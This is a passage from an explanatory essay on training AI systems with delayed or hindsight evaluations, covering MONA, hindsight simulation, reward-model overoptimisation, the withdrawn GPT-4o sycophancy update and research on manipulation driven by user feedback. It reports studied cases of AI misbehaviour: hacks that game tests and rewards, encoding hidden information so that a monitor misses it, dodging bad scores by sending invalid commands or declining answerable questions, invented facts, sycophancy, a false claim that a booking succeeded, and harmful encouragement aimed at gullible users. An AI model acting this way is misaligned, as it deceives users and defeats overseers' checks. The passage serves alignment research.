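The forecast predicts only the score that the reward model will give at the end of the reply, a few hundred tokens later, which is still immediate feedback. The same training could in principle produce a forecast, from the first sentence of a chat, of a rating given three months later, but only if the developer already has a model of such ratings. The forecast also depends on the policy that finishes the reply. A weak opening gets a high forecast if the policy usually recovers from it, and the forecast becomes outdated when the policy changes, although this had little effect in Nikulkov's tests.

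### Judging steps or judging results

A developer can also choose whether people judge the final result (*outcome supervision*) or each step towards it (*process supervision*). *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared the two on school mathematics. Outcome supervision led to about as many correct answers as process supervision, with less labelling. But getting correct reasoning as well required either judgments of the steps or a reward model that imitated such judgments.

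Step scores can be learned from final results, as Nikulkov's are, but so far they are less accurate than scores learned from labelled steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, his model scored 44.9 out of 100 after training only on whether final answers were right. The best comparable model scored 43.2. A model trained on labelled steps scored 78.3, though it was nine times larger.

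When evaluations are delayed, judging individual steps lets a supervisor give feedback without waiting for the result. For example, a supervisor can approve the plan for a year-long research project this week, before the project has run. But the approval is only as good as the supervisor's foresight, and scoring steps still leaves open how far back training should apply each score to earlier steps.

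### MONA

In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that training should not pass any later reward back to earlier steps. They are concerned with *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps, where an early step earns little but sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds these hacks because it passes the later reward back to the step that made it possible.

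MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts this link. Each action is reinforced by

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for anything that actually happens later. It can still learn long plans, but only plans whose every step looks promising to the overseer. A step that sets up a hack looks pointless or odd to someone who doesn't know about the hack, so it earns no approval, and the overseer doesn't have to detect anything.

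This is a deliberate use of the action-value reading of feedback. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next situation under some expert's policy, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. In the tutoring example, an expert who picks the opening at random averages 7.5 marks, while an agent that picks the opening with the higher action-value gets 8. If the approval is based on the best possible policy, the agent is optimal, but an overseer able to give that approval would already know what to do, which is the action-value objection.

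#### The three tests

The researchers built three environments in which a hack was possible, and gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards.

In the first, a language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passes them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. If the task is to recognise isosceles triangles, ten correct tests can all have the answer "true", and a program that always returns "true" passes them. The model given ordinary training learned tricks like this. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back. Under MONA, writing easy tests brought no benefit, because the reward for passing them came a step later. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had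 told the model at the start to program badly so that training would have something to improve.

In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey it through the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then rejected the English one. When the researchers switched the nationality and changed nothing else, the model's accuracy fell sharply. MONA's decisions did not depend on nationality, and were about as accurate as they could be without it.

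The monitor had little effect. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suspect that earlier training had already made the model unlikely to mention nationality openly.

The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and score twice. The original study solved this environment exactly and also trained a neural network on it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results for the network, ordinary training ended with the camera-blocking hack in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the hack occurred in 0.0% of cases and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

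The three tests show convincingly that myopic training can remove an incentive for hacks that span several steps. They don't measure how often such hacks arise on their own, because the researchers designed the environments to contain them. In a fourth environment, two agents could have colluded over a series of auctions, but they didn't settle on collusion even under ordinary training, so MONA had none to prevent.

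#### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn strategies that the overseer can't recognise as promising, even good ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach this way. Premise 5, that training against a score can find behaviour nobody could demonstrate, therefore holds only in part. MONA can find such behaviour only if the overseer could recognise it as promising. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most hacks.

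Developers can compromise by letting the agent count real rewards for a few steps ahead and rely on approval after that. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made the hack more likely, but it also helped when added noise made the approval less accurate. Even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which the agent did the task well without hacking.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take one step. A chatbot that tells the television customer what they want to hear gets its high rating at once, and so does an agent that persuades its overseer that a bad action will probably turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, but a developer who wants higher-level evaluations has a reason to make steps larger. If the whole project counts as one step, every trick within it is a one-step hack, which myopic training doesn't prevent.

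Ngo had already objected in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020) that a policy trained myopically might still learn to plan internally. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the training incentive to pursue hacks, and that an agent may still pursue them for other reasons.

#### Approval that has seen the outcome

The effect of myopic training depends heavily on how the overseer arrives at the approval. In the loan environment, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with a simulation, in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and its result became the approval. Training was still myopic, but the approval now depended on the outcome. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, because a summary that leaked it led the copy to better decisions.

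Farquhar and colleagues therefore order the ways of giving feedback from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. In the next, which the researchers expect will often be right, the overseer estimates how useful the action will be to the agent without seeing what the agent does next. Handing the forecast to a prediction market or a research team allows cleverer plans, but the forecasters may notice that a trick will work and raise their estimate without mentioning that it is a trick. The next option scores simulated outcomes, and the last scores real ones, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

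A model corrected with the real delayed evaluations, as premise 4 recommends, learns which kinds of step have led to high ratings later. If some of those steps earned high ratings by deceiving the later evaluator too, the model will approve of them as well, much as the prediction market would. A developer who instead relies on what an overseer can foresee gets safer approval but less accurate forecasts. This trade-off is mild when the later evaluator is hard to fool, as when a customer checks whether a television has 8K resolution. It is worse for a research project when the agent under evaluation writes the final report.

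In his own experiments, Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with learned approval, the only kind a developer would have in practice. He trained two simple classifiers on examples of behaviour, one to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

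Heath suggests that the main difficulty is now to build learned approval with enough foresight to be useful. The evidence for this is thin, because the best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, and most settings had a single run. An agent that usually fails at the task also has few opportunities to hack it, so the absence of hacking may reflect weak training rather than safe approval. Training with the same learned approval for a million steps would show whether the agent learns the task, the hack or neither.

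## Asking for the evaluation after the consequences are shown

A reward model for delayed evaluations has to predict both how a piece of advice will turn out and what the customer will then think of it. A developer can instead have a simulator predict what happens after the chat, and have an evaluator give a rating after seeing the simulated result. Only the outcome then has to be predicted, because the evaluator supplies the judgment.

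Evaluators give *foresight feedback* based on their own forecast of the consequences, and *hindsight feedback* after seeing the consequences, real or simulated. One advantage of simulating the consequences over waiting three months for them is that evaluators judge them by the values they hold today.

### How a chatbot's words inflate a forecast

Liang and colleagues define two values, which are both averages over the possible states of the world, s:

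foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · U(s)

U(s) is the customer's expected gain if s is the true state, given what they will do after the chat. The evaluator assigns s probability b(s) at the end of the chat, while the simulator assigns it probability w(s).

Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution. The customer gains 1 from buying a suitable set, loses 1 from buying an unsuitable one and gets 0 for buying nothing. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that the set has 8K and leaves the customer 90% sure, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so foresight feedback favours the lie. A more convincing lie that leaves the customer 99% sure has a foresight value of 0.98. But the simulator uses the product data, not the chat, so the hindsight value of either lie is −1.

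This works even with an unreliable simulator. If it wrongly shows the set as having 8K in a random 20% of runs, lying scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is still worse than honesty. Better wording can't make that error more likely, because the simulator doesn't receive the conversation. If the simulator is a language model, the developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The evaluator still remembers the chat, so a charming manner can affect the rating, but it can't change the result the evaluator sees.

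A simpler remedy would be to ask evaluators to think about the long term. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had 159 raters judge separately which language model advice they preferred and which they expected to help more in the longer term. One retrained model, which validated users' feelings less, had a 49.5% chance of ranking above the original on immediate preference and 56.3% on expected longer-term help, so people can tell the two questions apart. But the raters also thought the retrained model's advice was slightly more harmful, and nobody followed the advice to see how it turned out. Raters who forecast the longer term also still have to rely on the model's words.

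### How far ahead the evaluator has to see

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about evaluators who see only the first N steps of the consequences. It assumes that the evaluator chooses between two options using the same formula that reward models use for comparisons. The probability of choosing the first option then lies between the two values of

σ(β(ΔR ± E)), with E = γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

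Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), ΔR is the difference between the two options' full returns, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better one. The largest and smallest possible rewards in one step are r_max and r_min. E is the most that the unseen consequences could change the comparison. It shrinks towards 0 as N grows, so the evaluator's choices approach those of someone who had seen all the consequences.

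But E can stay large for a long time. With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and E is about 40 after three months of hindsight and about 2.5 after a year. These are worst cases, in which one option earns the maximum reward every day after the evaluator stops looking and the other earns nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator sees what would really happen, so it bounds the error from stopping too early but not the error from a wrong simulation. The case for simulated outcomes therefore depends on keeping the simulator independent of the chatbot's words.

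### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), on chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer has one requirement and chooses among three options. Each option has a price and eight features, such as resolution, and the product data lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. Only the chatbot can see this data, so the customer has to ask it about the options.

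The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop with the better service. Each of the three settings had 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

With *partial hindsight*, the simulated customer received limited information, such as whether the product they bought met the requirement, before picking a shop. With *oracle hindsight*, they received all the information about the outcome. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1, and true utility is the measure from the television example at the start, in which a product without the required feature counts as −1.

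| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Partial hindsight, weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct training on the comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct training on the comparisons | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

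Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Partial hindsight turned the average positive under both training methods, and oracle hindsight also aligned satisfaction with utility. With Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

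The weaker simulator was the chatbot's own model. It simulated outcomes less accurately, but most of the improvement remained. This is some evidence that the method works even when the simulator makes errors, although the simulator only had to work out simple facts about a product.

The effects also extended beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on tasks about made-up information was 0.44 before training. It rose to 0.50 after hindsight training for the shopping task, but fell to 0.43 when the model was trained on immediate feedback instead.

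### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online, with 20 people in each of ten shopping scenarios. They randomly assigned half of each group to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, then asked the chatbot about features and prices and decided whether to buy. After everyone rated the chatbot, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

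| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. After raters saw the outcome, the first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the second's hardly changed. The differences between the chatbots in hindsight rating and true utility are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each).

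Those p-values treat the participants as independent, but the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so people in the same scenario and group could see the same replies. The study therefore tests each chatbot in only ten scenarios. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across them, so the result probably isn't due to one or two unusual scenarios.

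The study is good evidence that people prefer the hindsight-trained chatbot once they know the facts. It is weaker evidence about delayed evaluations, because half the participants finished within five minutes and nobody spent money on a television or lived with one.

The researchers also checked whether their simulated customer, a language model, judged as people do. In ten further scenarios, 30 people each chose between two shops, and the model agreed with the majority every time. Its actions, such as buying or leaving, matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority in only 74% of scenarios would have a 5% chance of matching all ten. Agreement about shops also doesn't show that a language model can stand in for people judging research or personal advice.

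### Errors that a chatbot can exploit

Partial hindsight leaves some tricks undetected. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentions only A, and the customer buys it. Partial hindsight would show that A has adjustable racks, but not that B has them for $180 less.

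Waiting for real outcomes wouldn't solve this either, because a customer who has owned A for three months may still not know about B. Oracle hindsight solves it in experiments where a table lists every option. Outside such experiments, somebody has to estimate what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently.

Some simulator errors are also more harmful than the random ones in the television example. Suppose the simulator always wrongly gives one cheap television 8K resolution. The chatbot earns its best score by persuading customers to buy that set, which may require telling them that it has 8K. Liang and colleagues are right that the chatbot can't cause such errors with its words, but training can still teach the chatbot to exploit errors that are already there.

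Developers can find some of these errors by comparing simulations with records of what really happened. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that starts from a real conversation and a written description of the user. Several simulators, built on different models, play the user from the description. Judges identify where the simulated behaviour differs from the user's, and a model uses their comments to improve the description. This works for conversations because the real one is already on record, but a developer checking a simulated three-month outcome has to wait for the real outcome.

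### Outcomes that are far off or hard to judge

A simulator of distant consequences has to be a good forecaster, and language models can learn to forecast better from events whose outcomes are now known. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about news events. The model saw only articles published before a cut-off date and gave a probability, p. A second model, with access to later articles, determined what had happened. The reward was

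ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

This rewards accurate uncertainty. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.8 earns −0.50 on average, while an overconfident forecast of 0.95 earns −0.64. The second model's mistakes added noise, but the forecaster could not influence its verdicts because it never saw the forecasts.

On 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, training reduced the mean squared error from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, the model was barely better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. An untrained model seven times larger scored 0.211.

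Turtel and colleagues used past events, but developers can also run the process live, as in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each evening, a model forecasts events due the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The following evening, the system looks up the answers, fills in the rewards and trains the model on them. Forecasts from three open models improved over successive rounds.

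Both studies show that training on real outcomes can improve a forecaster. But they cover delays of a day to several weeks, so they are weak evidence that a simulator could predict what happens to a customer or a research project over several years. For such delays, the developer mostly moves the hard forecast from the evaluator to the simulator. The chatbot can then no longer persuade the evaluator to make a more favorable forecast, but the simulator's forecast may be no more accurate than the evaluator's.

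Some outcomes are also hard to judge even when they are shown. A simulator can report in one word whether a television has 8K resolution, but to show what a year of research achieved, it would have to summarize the findings. An evaluator who reads that summary for ten minutes is again quickly judging a persuasive text. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-stage consequences may need more elaborate simulations, adapted to the situation.

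### When the simulator has to read the output

In a shop, the chatbot's words can be withheld from the simulator because they affect the outcome only through what the customer does. The simulator needs only a record of which television the customer bought. But when a system writes a computer program, a contract or a research plan, people use the text itself. The simulator then needs that text to predict what will happen, so the system can learn to write text that leads to false predictions.

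This happened in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, where the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries once the approval came from a simulation that read them.

The developer can avoid the problem for a program by running the code instead of having a model predict what it will do, but there is no such shortcut for a research plan. Several simulators built on different models would be harder to mislead than one, but only if they don't share weaknesses.

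### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Hindsight corrects a mistaken evaluator by supplying better evidence. A developer could instead keep the original feedback and work out which belief it was based on, as Lang and Forré (2025) propose in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and some evaluators watching on video gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows that these evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball can count their feedback in favour of grasping.

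Earlier work from 2024 treated a belief as a probability distribution over everything the system might have done. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic for people and describe beliefs by features instead:

feedback = Σ (believed strength of a feature) × (value of the feature)

corrected score = Σ (actual strength of the feature) × (value of the feature)

Suppose a customer gives a chat a score of 2 when they believe the television has 8K but is overpriced, and 3 when they believe it has 8K and a fair price. Then 8K adds 2 to the score and a fair price adds 1. If the television in the first chat has neither, the corrected score for that chat is 0, so the false claim about 8K no longer raises the score.

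If the customer had believed in both features in every chat, the developer would know only that the two together are worth 3. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can really occur.

The correction requires knowing which features the evaluator cares about and what they believed. Lang and Forré don't expect developers to know this exactly. They show that a richer set of features can replace the evaluator's own if a suitable linear formula translates one into the other, and they suggest taking such features from a large pretrained model. Their work is theoretical, so nobody knows yet how well this would work in practice. For televisions, a developer could start by asking customers which features they think the set has.

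The developer also has to know the facts. A shop's database lists a television's resolution, but not whether the television will fail after two years. Modelling beliefs can therefore correct a customer's mistakes about the present, but the developer still has to forecast the future or wait.

### Training on real outcomes as they arrive

Companies already train on real outcomes that arrive quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer on users' responses. Cursor prefers this to simulation because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In a test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, and an edit can stay in place because nobody has noticed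 what is wrong with it.

Follow-up messages can also provide a more detailed signal. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, doesn't get one and complains. The method calculates how likely the model was to write each token of its answer, first without the complaint and then with the complaint in view:

signal = ln(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

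If the probability of a token falls from 40% to 10%, the signal is −1.39, and training makes that token less likely. This works when the user notices the problem straight away, but the television customer would have no complaint until delivery.

Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so a rating that takes three months would arrive about 430 versions late. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) handles late rewards, but for delays of several training steps. The method queues outputs that are waiting for a reward and adds a correction to the next update when the reward arrives. Raj proves that the corrections are unbiased if they eventually count in full and if the weights that adjust for changes in the policy are also unbiased. The second condition would probably be much harder to meet after 430 versions. Raj tested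 the method only on a decision problem small enough to write out as a table.

Longer delays remain mostly unexplored. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, observes that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected real follow-up ratings with BITE but did not train a model on them.

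Training on real outcomes doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Composer sometimes sends an invalid command when it tries to read a file or run a program, and Cursor originally left these cases out of the training data. Composer therefore learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are harder to get away with when training uses real users instead of simulations.

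In both cases, though, Composer avoided a bad score by producing no result to judge. A shopping chatbot trained only on ratings after delivery could do the same by talking customers out of any purchase that might disappoint them. The developer would also have to tell customers who bought nothing whether a suitable television had been available, and then ask them for ratings. In Liang and colleagues' human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so they couldn't have known what they had missed.

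## How optimisation separates the predicted evaluation from the real one

A reward model that predicts later ratings well for a chatbot's ordinary replies can still fail on the replies that training produces, because training also selects for replies that the reward model overrates.

### Quality and flattery

Suppose a chatbot's replies differ only in their quality, q, and in how much they flatter the user, f. Both average 0, have a variance of 1 and vary independently. Negative flattery is bluntness. Users enjoy flattery at the time and resent it later:

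immediate rating = q + f

delayed rating = q − 0.5f

The two ratings have a covariance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and variances of 2 and 1.25, so their correlation is 0.5/√(2 × 1.25), or 0.32. Among ordinary replies, each extra point of immediate rating is associated with an average of 0.5/2 = 0.25 extra points of delayed rating. If q and f follow normal distributions, the reply with the highest immediate rating out of 100 will score about 3.5 on that rating and about 0.9 on the delayed one. Choosing replies by immediate rating therefore still improves the delayed rating, even though the first is a poor guide to the second.

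Training can also change the mix of quality and flattery. Suppose its effort is limited by 4q² + f² = 20, so that one point of quality takes as much effort as two points of flattery. The policy with the highest immediate rating has q = 1 and f = 4. Its immediate rating is 5, so the pattern in ordinary replies would predict a delayed rating of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. The real delayed rating is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, which is worse than before training.

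Now suppose the developer trains on a predicted delayed rating, q + wf, where w is the reward model's estimate of flattery's weight in the delayed rating. The policy that maximises this score has f = 4wq.

| Score used in training | Quality | Flattery | Real delayed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| q + f, the immediate rating | 1.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 |
| q + 0.3f | 1.92 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| q, ignoring flattery | 2.24 | 0.00 | 2.24 |
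| q − 0.3f | 1.92 | −2.30 | 3.07 |
| q − 0.5f, the true delayed rating | 1.58 | −3.16 | 3.16 |
| q − f | 1.00 | −4.00 | 3.00 |

A model with a weight of −0.3 loses only 0.09 points compared with the best possible policy, and one with double the true weight loses 0.16. The delayed rating is above 2.24 for any negative weight and below it for any positive one. In this example, the sign of the corrected weight on flattery matters more than its size.

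This supports premise 3, that a few delayed labels are enough. If later ratings also vary by one point for unrelated reasons, and the developer can measure quality and flattery, then 16 delayed ratings of ordinary replies are enough to estimate the weight with a standard error of about 0.25. The estimate will have the right sign about 98% of the time.

But in the example, the developer knows which two features to measure. Real replies differ in thousands of ways, and a wrong sign on one feature that is easy to change can outweigh correct signs on many that are hard to change. The example also assumes that each feature has a linear effect, although a little warmth might please users later too and only heavy flattery annoy them. And it assumes that the user's later tastes don't depend on how much flattery they have received.

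### Why extrapolated predictions are more exposed

With normal distributions, only about one ordinary reply in 30,000 has a flattery of 4 or more. A million immediate ratings would include about 30 such replies, while 200 delayed ratings would almost certainly include none. The developer has evidence of how users rate heavy flattery immediately, but not of how their later ratings differ. If the model applies no correction where it has no data, its prediction for these replies is just the immediate rating.

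The search also favours replies whose correction is uncertain. Suppose 1,000 candidate replies are equally good. The model's typical error is 0.1 points for the 900 of a familiar type and 1 point for the 100 of an unfamiliar type. The most overrated familiar reply will score about 0.3 points too high, and the most overrated unfamiliar one about 2.5, so the top score will almost always go to an unfamiliar reply.

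*CriticHack* (2026) reports an example from robot learning in which the evaluation of a visual reward model masked failures on the subset of cases that optimisation amplifies.

### The overoptimisation curves

*Overoptimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where the target evaluation starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, since enough human labels would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on preference labels from the gold model, then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

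They measured how far a policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the original policy. This is the average, over the new policy's replies, of

ln(probability under the new policy / probability under the original policy)

The unit is the nat. One way to optimise is best-of-n, which draws n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, the change in gold score, R, followed these curves:

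best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early improvement and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 replies, and the gain falls back to zero at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and the gain falls back to zero at 55 nats.

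Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but the proxies did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy five times larger scored better overall but did not overoptimise more.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to replies outside the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the downturn. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, optimisation partly selects for noise, but the gold score still rises. Similarly, in the flattery example, picking the best of 100 ordinary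 replies still gives a gain, though a smaller one than the immediate ratings suggest.

These curves are optimistic for delayed evaluation, because every label came from the target itself, while end-of-chat ratings measure something else. In the flattery example, a model trained on unlimited immediate ratings would predict them perfectly, but optimising against it would still lead to a delayed rating of −1. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out this kind of mismatch between labels and what people really want.

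### What later work changes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

In more recent experiments, the gold score levelled off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters under a penalty for moving away from the original policy. They calculated the share of the proxy's improvement that the gold score did not back:

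unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

By the end of training, this share was 41% to 66%, depending on the policy and the proxy. The researchers credit the penalty with preventing a fall. A developer who saw only the proxy's scores would have greatly overestimated the progress, but the policies ended training only slightly worse than at their best.

The policies learned different bad habits depending on what each proxy rewarded. A proxy built on the language model Qwen scored invented details above admissions of uncertainty. Policies trained against it made up facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95%. A proxy built on Llama instead rewarded the appearance of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Policies trained against the Llama proxy left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered,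 up from 10% and 21%.

Both proxies scored replies that adopted a user's wrong suggestion about the same as other replies, although the gold score for them was clearly lower. Training barely changed the policies' tendency to follow such suggestions, which resembles the row of the table where the reward model ignores flattery. This is some evidence from real language models that the sign of a weight matters a great deal.

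The number of labels also limits how much a policy can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which every possible reply has an independent, normally distributed quality:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the allowed KL divergence from the original policy, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of quality, and p the share of all replies that could answer a given prompt. With p = 0.1, 200 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.7σ, and 200,000 allow at most 4.6σ, so a thousand times as many labels raise the limit by only 69%. With 200 comparisons, increasing the KL divergence beyond about 3.7 nats doesn't raise the limit further.

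In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold reward model, the best achievable gold score grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. The theory assumes that all labels measure the target, so immediate ratings count only to the extent that they agree with the delayed ones. A developer with a million immediate ratings and 200 delayed ones should therefore probably allow much less optimisation than they would with a million delayed ratings.

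### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company finished rolling out an update to the model on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

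The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In the flattery example, giving immediate ratings a small share of the total weight might be enough to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal is q − 0.3f and immediate ratings, q + f, get a share s of the weight. The combined score is then q + (1.3s − 0.3)f, so the weight on flattery becomes positive once s exceeds about 23%. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights.

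Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely collected the same kind of judgment that the update had been trained on. A trial like this can't detect a difference between immediate and delayed evaluations, however many people take part.

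OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment without published measurements. The update also changed the use of memory and added fresher data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily in future. This should reduce flattery that users come to resent, but not if the chatbot changes what satisfies them.

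### Training on users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the main training signal. They repeatedly had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users and trained it on their ratings. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told users, who couldn't see the error, that the booking had gone through.

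In one version of a therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while treating the other 98% properly.

Learning the correct sign for the average weight on flattery would not prevent this. If flattery has a weight of +1 in the later evaluations of 2% of users and −0.5 in those of the rest, the average weight is −0.47, and a policy that treats everyone alike will avoid flattery. But a policy that can recognise the 2% scores higher if it flatters only them.

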